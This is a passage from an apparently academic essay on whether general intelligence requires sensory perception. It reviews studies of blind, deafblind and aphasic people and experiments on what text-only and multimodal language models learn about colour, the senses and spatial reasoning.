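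### The word "rainbow" in a blind person's brain

Barsalou and Prinz hold that a concept is partly a re-enacted perception. If so, a person born blind should have trouble with "rainbow", because she has never perceived one. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people as they heard words. Some words named things a blind person cannot perceive, such as "rainbow" and "red", and others named comparable things she can perceive, such as "rain" and "square".

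In the blind participants, but not the sighted ones, an area near the front of the left temporal lobe responded more to the words for things blind people cannot perceive, such as "rainbow", than to the words for things they can. This area lies within a region that, in both groups, responded more to abstract words such as "freedom" than to words for everyday objects such as "cup". Blind people therefore seem to process words like "rainbow" somewhat as both blind and sighted people process abstract words.

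The word "freedom" has meaning even though freedom has no look or feel, so "rainbow" probably has meaning for a blind person too. A brain scan cannot show how well someone understands a word, though. Blind people have also felt rain and heard it fall, so their idea of a rainbow is connected to things they have perceived.

### Compensation through touch

Ostarek and Bottini (2021) base an objection on that connection in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. Blind people judge the meanings of words such as "glimmer" and "stare" much as sighted people do, but they may do so using their other senses. Things that glimmer are usually smooth, and staring takes muscular effort. If so, the studies show that one sense can replace another, but not that concepts require no senses at all.

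Two studies from 2025 looked for this kind of replacement. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted ones to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each of several senses. The blind group rated touch 3.35 on average, and the sighted group rated it 2.74. The difference appeared for instruments, food, fabrics and smelly things, but not for animals. Their ratings for vision (4.09 and 4.36) did not differ significantly. But the question was about how *people* experience these things, so the vision ratings show that blind people know what sight is like for others, not that their own concepts have visual content.

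Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, had 25 early-blind and 25 sighted Italians memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", sometimes with their hands behind their backs. Both groups remembered fewer phrases about handling things in this posture. Dutriaux and Bottini expected blind people to remember fewer "see" phrases too, because they explore objects with their hands. Instead, the blind group remembered more "see" phrases with their hands behind their backs, while posture had no effect on the sighted group's memory for them. The result suggests some link between "seeing" and the hands in blind people, but it gives little support to a theory that predicted the opposite effect.

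The evidence for touch is clearer in tasks about space. In *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps*, Szubielska, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024) had people feel a target on a raised map and then place a disc at the matching spot in an empty space, which was often larger or smaller than the map. Blind people were as accurate as blindfolded sighted people, and faster. Those blind from early childhood seemed to remember proportions, such as a fifth of the way from the right edge, instead of enlarging or shrinking a mental picture. If part of our concept of space comes from perception, as Chalmers suspects, touch can provide that part as well as sight can.

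### Blind mathematicians

Blind people have done outstanding work even in geometry, although many mathematicians say they think in pictures. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that the elements of his thought were "of visual and some of muscular type". *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) mentions Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind in his first year and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, and Bernard Morin, who first constructed a sphere eversion, a way of turning a sphere inside out. Leonhard Euler, who often appears on such lists, is a poor example because he was blind only for his last 17 years (Nautilus, *Why Blind People Are Better at Math*).

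A basic sense of number does not depend on sight either. *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (2020) describes a study of 24 people born blind and 15 others. The study found that the ability to estimate quantities develops without visual experience, as does its connection to arithmetic with symbols.

To see whether this extends to advanced mathematics, Amalric and colleagues scanned three blind mathematicians and compared them with 15 sighted ones. Subject A lost his sight gradually between the ages of 3 and 10 and teaches arithmetic and geometry at a leading French university. Subject B went blind at 11 and is known for a breakthrough in contact geometry. Subject C was born without eyes, wrote a doctoral thesis on the lambda calculus (a formal system for describing computation) and works as a research engineer. The mathematicians listened to statements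 such as "The Euclidean orthogonal group has exactly two connected components" and judged whether each was true, false or meaningless.

A and B got 66.7% and 78.6% of the difficult mathematical statements right, compared with 63% for the sighted group. C got only 44.4%, although he did as well as the sighted group on statements about other subjects. His low score could be because the statements covered analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and his research was in another field. It could also be evidence that sight matters, since he is the only one of the three who never saw anything. But on a second set of simpler statements, he got 83.3% of the geometry right, compared with 79.9% for the sighted group, and geometry is where a lack of sight should do the most harm.

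Thinking about mathematics activated largely the same brain areas in the blind mathematicians as in the sighted ones, though the activity was weaker and less extensive in C. It also activated the visual cortex in all three blind men. Amalric and colleagues suggest that this reflects either mental imagery or a new function for the visual cortex. C reported no imagery, which favours the second explanation in his case. Only one of the three was blind from birth, so the scans are weaker evidence than Saunderson's career, but both indicate that advanced mathematics does not have to develop from visual experience.

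### Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller

People who can neither see nor hear have fewer ways to compensate. Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight, her hearing, nearly all of her sense of smell, and much of her sense of taste to scarlet fever at age two. Touch was the only one of the five senses she kept in full. Samuel Gridley Howe, who ran a school for the blind in Boston, began teaching her in 1837 by attaching labels in raised letters to objects such as keys and spoons. She learned to read and write, and to converse by spelling words with her fingers.

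An illness left Helen Keller deaf and blind at 19 months, but she kept touch, smell and taste, and she had already learned a few words. She became a well-known author and lecturer. In her autobiography, she describes how her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. This is close to Harnad's account of how a first set of words gets its meaning, with touch in place of sight.

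The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas has used the education of deafblind children to argue that language can make up for missing senses, and that AI might therefore not need a body. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, reply that Helen Keller's education depended on the senses she still had. They are right about Keller. She felt both the word "water" spelled into her hand and the water itself, so her case cannot show what the word would have meant to her if she had never felt water.

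Efimov and colleagues also describe four students from a Soviet boarding school for deafblind children in Zagorsk who graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in the 1970s. All four had learned to speak before they lost their sight and hearing. Two could still hear a little, and the other two could see well enough to travel around the city on public transport. Soviet accounts wrongly described all four as totally deaf and blind from birth, and some philosophers took them as proof that education could build a mind from nothing.

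### Why nobody has tested a life without senses

Even Bridgman could feel heat, pain, her own movements and the pull of gravity. Ostarek and Bottini explain that such cases cannot settle whether general intelligence requires sensory perception, because most concepts draw on several senses. A study of people who lack one sense can show that this sense is unnecessary, but not that people could do without all their senses. People born without hands, for example, understand what hands do, but they have watched other people use theirs.

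A baby with no senses would be unlikely to survive, and if she did, she could not show what she understood. There is therefore no case that could test Chalmers's view that she would probably never become able to think.

People born blind reason about the same range of subjects as everyone else, so general intelligence doesn't require sight. It doesn't require hearing either, since deaf children who grow up with a sign language become generally intelligent adults. Bridgman and Keller became generally intelligent with neither sight nor hearing after the age of two, but both had already seen and heard for more than a year and a half. Every human learner may still need at least one sense that reaches the outside world, and touch may be enough.

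### Reasoning after losing language

People with severe aphasia have lost much of their language to a stroke or other brain injury but can still see, hear and move. Language models have the opposite combination. Some people whose vocabulary and grammar are severely impaired can still do mathematics, reason logically and about causes, plan, find their way around, and work out what someone else believes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) cite these abilities in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* to argue that thinking does not take place in language.

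*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed much of the brain's language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and P.R. could write the names of only 2 out of 60. Both could still judge whether the events in pictures were plausible.

Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The language network responds to spoken, written and signed sentences, but mathematics, some kinds of logical reasoning and reading computer code activate a different network. The separation is not complete, since in the same work on pictured events, healthy people's language network responded to the pictures even though the task does not require that network.

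Even if adults don't reason in language, they don't necessarily reason with material from their senses. The brain network that handles mathematics and logic is not a sensory one, and mathematicians who cannot see use many of the same brain areas as those who can. A model trained to predict text might also learn more than how people express their thoughts. It might develop something that functions like that network, because predicting the next line of a proof is easier for a system that can follow the proof.

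### Growing up without language

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, reply that language does much more for thought than Fedorenko and colleagues allow. Part of their evidence also comes from aphasia. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, tested 60 people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. When asked to arrange pictures into a story, people with aphasia earned 35% of the available points and the others 61%, although the two groups matched photographs of faces about equally well.

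This difference is hard to interpret because the damaged area was, on average, more than four times as large in the people with aphasia. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect. Only about five of the 37 were significantly impaired at ordering the pictures by the norms for their age. Aphasia may therefore lower reasoning scores on average, but even a few people who reason well with almost no language show that an adult can do so.

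Lupyan and colleagues have stronger evidence from childhood. They cite studies in which deaf children who had no access to a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Adults with aphasia can usually still understand what others believe, so Lupyan and colleagues suggest that people need language to develop this ability but not to keep using it. The claim about thought has the same form, since it too requires only that a person once had the ability. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their firmest conclusion to mature brains and call the evidence on development complex and controversial, so the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest.

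Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned only a limited amount of language. She did well on several tests of visual and spatial ability but much worse on tests that required reasoning, such as Raven's Matrices, which involves finding the piece that completes a pattern. Seeing, touching and moving around for 32 years had not been enough for her to develop ordinary reasoning. However, she is only one person, and growing up without language also meant missing most of what other people teach, so her case cannot separate the effect of language from that of schooling and company.

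Lupyan and colleagues think that much of what language provides is what other people teach. A child who learns a vocabulary also learns the distinctions that earlier generations built into it. Hardly anyone could invent a system of number words on their own, and people who have none struggle with exact quantities even if they live in a society that counts. Lupyan and colleagues think that language models benefit in the same way. They predict that an AI system trained only on non-linguistic data would match animals in many respects but struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. If they are right, a system that learned only from video would lack something at least as important as what a text-only model lacks.

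No human has ever been in the position of a text-only model, with language but no senses. Keller had language and a few senses, while Chelsea had sight and touch but went 32 years without language.

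## How much of the perceived world text carries

A text-only model may not need senses if the writing of people who can perceive the world contains most of what perception would have taught the model. One reason for doubt is that people seldom write down what every reader can already see. A recipe writer will specify a green banana, because that is unusual, but will just write "banana" for a yellow one. But perception also influences which words people use together, even when they aren't describing how anything looks.

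### Recovering colour from word use

The simplest way to turn word use into vectors is to count neighbouring words. Suppose that, in every thousand uses, three colour words appear near "sunset", "fire" and "sea" this often (the numbers are invented):

| | sunset | fire | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| orange | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| blue | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, and the distance between "red" and "orange" is

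$$\sqrt{(8-9)^2 + (9-6)^2 + (1-1)^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2.$$

To see whether these distances reflect what people see, one can compare them with distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which the gap between two colours corresponds roughly to how different they look. For the standard red, orange and blue of a computer screen, the comparison is as follows:

| Pair | Distance between words | Distance between colours |
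|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 3.2 | 61 |
| red and blue | 12.8 | 176 |
| orange and blue | 11.7 | 199 |

The two columns use different units, so only their order matters. Both put red and orange closest together, but they disagree about which of the other two pairs is further apart. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the number of comparisons:

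$$\tau = \frac{2 - 1}{3} \approx 0.33.$$

A value of 1 means the same order throughout, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made this kind of comparison with 18 common colour words, which form 153 pairs. They located each word in CIELAB by averaging the colour samples that people called by that name, and took word vectors from three early language models trained only on text. One of these models, BERT, scored highest, at 0.26, with vectors from sentences found on the web. At that score, about 63% of the comparisons agreed, against 50% by chance. An older method that gives each word a single fixed vector scored 0.23. Text therefore contained real but rough information about how colours look, and much of it was available without a large model.

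Abdou and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts word vectors into positions in CIELAB, and tested it on colour samples they had left out. It explained about three quarters of the variation, beyond what the same method achieved with the colours shuffled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every sample got its vector from the names people gave it, and samples with the same name look alike. A formula fitted to some reds can therefore place other reds without capturing how red relates to orange. Even arbitrary vectors for the 18 words might have done well. The comparison by rank is better evidence because it doesn't involve fitting a formula to known colour positions.

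Warm colours matched human perception better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest this is because the things people talk about are often warm-coloured, while blue and green tend to be in the background. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well. Both results fit the idea that a model learns about appearance only to the extent that it affects which words people choose.

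### What distances cannot settle

Even perfect distances between colours may not be enough to tell which colour is which. Imagine four colours evenly spaced around a circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. If you swap red and green, every distance stays the same, so a learner who knew only the distances could not tell which of the two positions was red.

Real colour space is less symmetrical than this. The strongest yellow, for example, is much lighter than the strongest blue. Text also connects colours with other things, such as blood and grass, and the more connections it makes, the fewer ways there are to rearrange the colours without breaking some of them. A model may therefore be able to work out which region of the space is red, but it still would not know how red looks, any more than Mary did in her black-and-white room.

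A few examples may be enough to connect what a model has learned about how words relate to one another to something outside those relations. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described small grid worlds to language models, showed them what a word such as "left" meant there, and asked about related words such as "right". They ran similar tests with colours. Smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 applied the examples to several words it had not been shown. It could do this only because it had already learned from text how the words relate. But the worlds consisted of text, so the experiment did not connect any word to a thing the model could see.

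*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites related work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on space and time. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear formulas to read the approximate locations of places, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines, from the internal vectors of text-only models. As with colour, they fitted the formulas to the correct answers, so the result shows that the models contained the information but not that they could use it. The result is also less surprising than the one for colour, because nobody sees latitude and most people learn where distant cities are from maps and books.

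### A proof about meaning and text

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much unit tests could teach Bender and Koller's imagined learner, which reads code but never sees it run. To study this mathematically, they gave the learner more information than any real text would. It can choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always get a true answer.

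The learner must use these answers to build a summary of each expression. It succeeds if the summaries of any two expressions, together with a context, are enough to tell whether the expressions have the same value in that context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning. The learner does not need to know what the values are.

Whether the learner can succeed depends on the language. In ordinary arithmetic, "2 + 6" equals 8 wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if all its expressions keep their values like this, and prove that the learner can always emulate such a language. The learner goes through every possible string of symbols in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position as the summary. "2 + 6" and "8" get the same position, so the learner can tell that they are equal without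 knowing what a number is.

The learner can fail when an expression's value depends on context, as it does in programs with variables. Take a family of programs that each check whether $n < M$. Each program states its own $n$, but the learner doesn't know $M$, which is the same in all of them and may be infinite. The learner has to work out when "$n < M$" has the same value as "true". If $M$ is infinite, the two are always equal. Suppose the learner asks about a finite list of values, the largest of which is $n_q$, and hears "equal" every time. It would have heard exactly the same answers if

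$$M = n_q + 1,$$

but in that case "$n < M$" is false for every $n$ above $n_q$. The learner's summaries would be the same in both cases, so they must be wrong in one of them. However many questions it asks, some value of $M$ will defeat it.

The proof requires that $n$ have no upper limit, that the learner never make a mistake, and that it finish asking questions before it finds out which $n$ it will face. If $n$ can't exceed a million, the learner can find $M$, or find that it is larger than a million, in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues point this out. They also say they prove nothing about natural language, though they expect a similar result there.

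The learner in the proof fails because it has finite evidence about an unlimited range of cases, and a camera would not change that. Someone who ran the programs and watched what they printed would have the same problem after any finite number of runs. The proof is therefore also less about senses than the paper's title suggests.

Later work has replaced some of the assumptions with more realistic ones. In 2022, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen considered a learner that gets no answers to questions but has perfectly learned how likely people are to write each text. If the writers follow certain principles of cooperative conversation, such as not saying what is redundant, the learner can work out from these probabilities which sentences follow from which. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu, Merrill and others trained actual language models on artificial languages. The models learned which expressions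 were equivalent when each expression had the same value in every context, and did worse when values depended on context. So context dependence makes meaning harder to learn from text, but outside the original proof the difficulty is a matter of degree.

### Smell, touch and movement

If perception adds something that text lacks, concepts learned from text should differ measurably from concepts learned with the senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes looking for such differences, on the grounds that without them there is little reason to say that grounding matters. The best-known evidence of a difference is in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

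Xu and colleagues had four language models rate thousands of English words on 18 scales and compared the answers with ratings that earlier researchers had collected from more than 4,000 people. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. Six covered the senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body), and measured, for example, how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five were motor scales, which measured how much people use parts of the body such as the hands or torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also learned from images.

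On some scales, the models' ratings were very close to people's average ratings. For pleasantness, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. But correlations with an average are hard to compare across scales, because people agree with one another more on some scales than on others. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as much as those people agreed with one another. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

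| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A third measure combined the scales of each kind and compared which words the models and people treated as similar. How similar "pasta" is to another word, for example, depends on its taste, smell and appearance together. The two OpenAI models had an average correlation with people of about 0.41 on the non-sensorimotor scales, 0.39 on the sensory ones and 0.19 on the motor ones. For the two Google models, the figures were about 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09. The models were therefore consistently weak on movement, but on this measure the OpenAI models did almost as well on the sensory scales as on the non-sensorimotor ones.

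GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images helped, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model can reach about that level without learning from images.

A poor rating is also hard to interpret. A model asked to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience flowers through smell is estimating a human average. It may fail because text doesn't contain the information, or because the model has the information but converts it into a number badly. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the gap.

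Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, fitted a formula to predict people's ratings of words from simple word vectors, which were built from Chinese web pages and news. On words left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.62 across 11 sensory and motor scales, with the highest for vision (0.78) and the lowest for taste (0.39). For "breakfast", the formula predicted a taste rating of 3.0, while people gave 4.5. For "longing", it predicted 3.6 for sensations inside the body, and people gave 4.2.

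Predictions for taste and smell may have been poor partly because most words have nothing to do with either sense. More than 80% of the words had ratings below 1 on these scales, so there was little variation to predict. Still, the vectors contained a good deal of information about the senses, even though they were derived only from word use.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how strongly 2,358 English words relate to the senses and movement, then tested it on 1,572 other words. The similarities among words in the model's ratings correlated with those in people's ratings at 0.19 before this training and 0.72 after it. Training on Dutch words raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. It also improved the model's ratings for movement, although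 the Dutch data covered only the senses.

GPT-4o-mini must already have had much of the information it needed to rate the other 1,572 words, because the ratings of the 2,358 training words contain no facts about them. It presumably learned how to use the scale. This would also explain why training on multiple-choice questions about the senses hardly helped, since those questions didn't show how people use the scale. The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of text, because GPT-4o-mini also accepts images and may have learned some of this information from them. But images had not taught it to give good ratings, since its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's before the extra training.

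Both studies needed human ratings to extract the information, just as the colour studies needed people to say which samples were red. A text-only system can have a great deal of information about the senses and still need help from someone who has them to express it on a human scale. This is a limitation, though a few thousand ratings are far less input than a childhood of looking and touching.

### Emotions and abstract ideas

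Chlapanis and colleagues found that language models also differ from people on abstract words such as "justice", for which text might be expected to be enough because they don't refer to anything visible. They asked 21 models to list properties or situations associated with 293 abstract nouns, a task earlier researchers had given to people. They then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor experiences, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and word associations.

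The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned fewer inner states. Chlapanis and colleagues also checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories gave similar figures, 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

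The comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the human figures are group averages. Individual people have odd associations that cancel out in a group, whereas asking one model ten times, as Chlapanis and colleagues did, is more like asking one person ten times. It would be fairer to compare a model with an individual. But averaging can't explain why all the models rely so heavily on word associations, or why they resemble one another more than they resemble people.

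Lack of images does not explain it either, since the models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all of which accept images. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. So the models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, but emotion is not what they mention first. For general intelligence, answering correctly when asked matters more, though what comes to mind first can affect which ideas a reasoner tries on an open-ended problem.

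Comparing a scene with a description of it can also show what text leaves out. In Du, Lu and colleagues' *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), a text-only model read descriptions of 2,180 emotional videos, while a multimodal model watched the videos. Each model repeatedly picked the odd one out of three. Du and colleagues used these choices to build a map of the videos for each model, then used each map to predict which emotion each video evoked. The right emotion was among the top three predictions for 72% of the videos with the text-only model's map and 70% with the multimodal model's map.

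The descriptions therefore conveyed the main emotion about as well as the videos did, but lost some finer distinctions. Only the model given the videos separated romance from sexual desire, and its map better matched the brain activity of five people who had watched them. Since the two models came from different developers, some of these differences may come from the models themselves rather than from the use of text or video.

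### Text that prepares a model to see

If text contains much of what people perceive, learning from text should make it easier to learn to see. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested which kinds of text help. They trained 16 language models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as code, mathematics, law, literature or writing about food. They then connected each model to the same vision encoder and trained it on the same data, first a million captioned images and then 3.5 million instructions and questions, more than half with images. Any difference in how well the models handled images had to come from the text.

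Han and colleagues measured this with 16 existing tests, which they put into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| General | Recognising what is in a picture | Varied web text, training on images |
| Reading and charts | Reading signs, documents and graphs | Varied web text, training on images |
| Knowledge | Science and mathematics problems with diagrams | Text with a lot of reasoning |
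| Vision-centric | Counting objects, judging depth, visual puzzles | Text with a lot of reasoning, some visual description |

Models trained on writing about art and food, which often describes how things look, were among the best on the vision-centric tests. But when Han and colleagues varied the proportions of the training text, a small amount of visual description gave most of the benefit, and more of it added little. Text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best mixture they found had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

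The differences were modest. Models trained on the two dozen mixtures in this search averaged between 30.7% and 32.7% across the 16 tests. Han and colleagues then trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each. The one with more reasoning in its training text scored 38.6% on the visual tests, and the one trained on a mixture chosen for language tasks scored 37.3%.

Text did much less for perception than for reasoning about what was in a picture. When Han and colleagues tried three different vision encoders, more reasoning text improved the knowledge and vision-centric scores with all three, but had no consistent effect on recognising things or reading. Those abilities depended more on the encoder and on the training with images. When the researchers removed the image questions meant to train perception, scores for general recognition and for reading and charts fell the most, even though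 the text training was the same.

The models may have done some of the apparent visual reasoning without using the pictures. In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained the larger models on the questions with the pictures removed, then trained them with the pictures included. This raised the average score of the model trained on the language mixture from 37.3% to 38.2%. Scores improved most on the knowledge tests but fell on the reading and chart tests. A model can evidently answer some questions about a picture by guessing from the wording and from what it already knows, so a higher score on those tests does not always mean that it used the picture better.

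The reasoning was also poor in absolute terms. Han and colleagues asked smaller models to explain their answers, and another model judged whether the explanations were logically sound. It judged 4.5% sound when the training text contained no code reasoning, and 9.5% when it contained only code reasoning. The explanations also became about six times as long, which may just reflect the style of the training text. These models were tiny by current standards, so the increase is more informative than the low percentages.

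Han and colleagues reversed the order that Brooks recommended, in which sensing comes before reasoning. Their models first learned to reason from text, and what they learned carried over to images when vision was added. But the vision encoders had already been trained on large numbers of images before the experiment, so the text-trained models did not have to learn to see from scratch.

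## Whether training on images improves reasoning in text

Han and colleagues' results suggest that learning from text helps a model reason about pictures. If perception matters for general intelligence, learning from pictures should also help a model reason about problems that contain only words. Researchers can test this by comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained on pictures.

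### Chalmers's prediction

Chalmers thinks that sensing boosts thinking in people, who sometimes do better at mathematics by picturing a problem. He expects much less of a boost in language models. Suppose a text-only model and a multimodal model have a similar size and design and get the same information, with the multimodal model's images spelled out as text for the text-only model. He predicts that, if both are powerful enough, they should do about equally well on tasks posed in words, because the format of the information makes little difference.

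Chalmers's evidence dates from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 came in one version with vision and one without, and Chalmers reports that the two usually got equal or very similar scores on law school exams and other standardised tests. The version with vision sometimes scored slightly higher, perhaps because the images had supplied relevant information missing from the text. But exams like these are a poor test of whether images help, because nearly everything a law student needs to know is already in writing.

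Meeting his condition of equal information also takes a lot of computation. At one token per number, the text-only model would have to read 588 tokens for every image patch that the multimodal model receives. Most experiments therefore give the multimodal model more information and test whether the extra information improves its answers to questions in text.

### Pictures against blank padding

Comparing a model trained on ordinary text and captioned images with one trained on the same text alone doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the second model also lacks the captions. A model that never receives a photograph captioned "a cat asleep on a radiator", for example, also misses a sentence about where cats sleep. If the second model later does worse, missing text like this could be the reason.

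In *More Than Seeing* (October 2026), Wu and colleagues solved this problem by giving both models in each pair the same text, including the captions, but giving only one of them the images. For the other model, they replaced every image patch with the same contentless vector, which indicated that a picture was present and how much space it took up, but not what was in it.

The models in the six pairs ranged from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, which are the internal numbers, adjusted by training, that a model uses for any one token. The training data had 250 billion tokens of ordinary text, such as web pages, books and academic papers, and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents, with image patches counted as tokens. The models started from scratch without a separately trained vision encoder, so anything they learned about pictures came from this data.

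The researchers first compared the models' loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. They measured the effect of the pictures as

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{pad}} - L_{\text{img}}}{L_{\text{img}}},$$

where $L_{\text{pad}}$ is the loss of the model with padding and $L_{\text{img}}$ is the loss of the model with images. A positive value means that the pictures helped. On the text that came with images, $\Delta$ grew from 3.35% at the smallest training budget to 8.09% at the largest. This is unsurprising, since a caption is easier to predict for a model that can see the picture. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stayed between −0.095% and 0.128%, with a mean of −0.006%. Learning from pictures therefore made practically no difference to how well a model predicted text that came without them.

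Training on images also made little difference to scores on 15 general language tests, which covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, logic and programming. The largest model with images averaged 46.33%, and the matching model with padding averaged 45.75%. At 590 million active parameters, the model with padding scored slightly higher.

### Where the pictures helped

Wu and colleagues also gave the models 15 spatial reasoning tests, again entirely in text. The table shows the largest pair's scores at the end of training. The last column shows the average lead of the model trained with images across 13 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

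| Kind of problem | Task | Images | Padding | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Find, describe or count objects in a described scene | 40.0% | 33.5% | 2.9 points |
| Navigation | Follow or find a route | 44.6% | 42.0% | 3.0 points |
| Planning | List the moves that build a tower of blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% | 5.2 points |
| Spatial relations | Work out where one thing is relative to another | 44.0% | 41.2% | Within 0.6 of zero |
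| Geometry | Identify shapes, calculate lengths and angles | 48.1% | 44.0% | Within 0.6 of zero |
| Physical common sense | Choose the better way to do an everyday task | 61.2% | 57.5% | Within 0.6 of zero |
| Average | | 44.25% | 39.87% | 1.9 points |

Localization, navigation and planning all require a model to track, and often update, an arrangement of things. Wu and colleagues suggest that images help with this, and that a model can more often solve the other problems using verbal rules or facts it has read. They do not claim to have found the mechanism.

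Training on images gave no lasting advantage on questions about physical common sense, which cover how people use objects, what things are made of and what supports what. This counts somewhat against the view, held by LeCun, that text leaves out how the physical world works. However, still images don't show anything falling or breaking, so video might have helped more.

The final lead of 4.4 points probably overstates the benefit. It was more than twice the average lead over the 13 checkpoints, and the model with padding was slightly ahead at three of them. The lead also did not grow steadily with model size. It was 0.3, 3.6, 0.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.4 points, from the smallest pair to the largest. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, and a second run might have produced different leads.

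The scores were unstable, as in the planning test, Blocksworld. In this test, a model reads a description of blocks on a table and has to list every move needed to build a particular tower. A single illegal move or an unfinished tower counts as a failure. Over the last three checkpoints, the model with images succeeded 10.9%, 21.8% and then 27.6% of the time, while the model with padding succeeded 10.6%, 5.9% and then 21.0% of the time. Most of the final lead came from towers of three or four blocks, where the model with images succeeded about 67% of the time and the model with padding about 50%. With five to twelve blocks, they succeeded 16.6% and 13.0% of the time.

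The two models also failed in different ways. In 1,121 of its 1,964 attempts, the model with padding made only legal moves but did not build the right tower, usually because it stopped too soon. The model with images did this 523 times, but it was twice as likely to attempt an impossible move, such as picking up a block that had another on top of it. Wu and colleagues think the pictures may have helped the model organise the whole tower without helping it carry out each step. But the difference in how often the models stopped too soon could also come from chance variation between training runs.

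Wu and colleagues checked 27 correct answers by hand, from models of all sizes, and found consistent reasoning behind only 13. In one case, the largest model trained with images had to follow a five-move route between objects on a grid. It got one move wrong and misplaced several objects, but still named the right destination.

Model size affected spatial scores far more than images did. Among models given padding instead of images, the average score rose from 15.1% in the smallest to 39.9% in the largest. The largest of these beat the second-largest model with images, which scored 30.3%. Models can therefore learn a good deal of spatial reasoning without images, which counts against the claim that they need images to learn it. The results are more favourable to the claim that images make this learning more efficient, because a model with images may reach a given score at a smaller size.

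### What it costs to add pictures

The October experiment does not show what a developer gives up by adding images to a text-only model, because a model that reads blank padding wastes computation on it. Largely the same team had studied this in July in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared models trained only on text with models that also received image data equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the amount of text.

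They fitted the lowest loss on ordinary text with the curve

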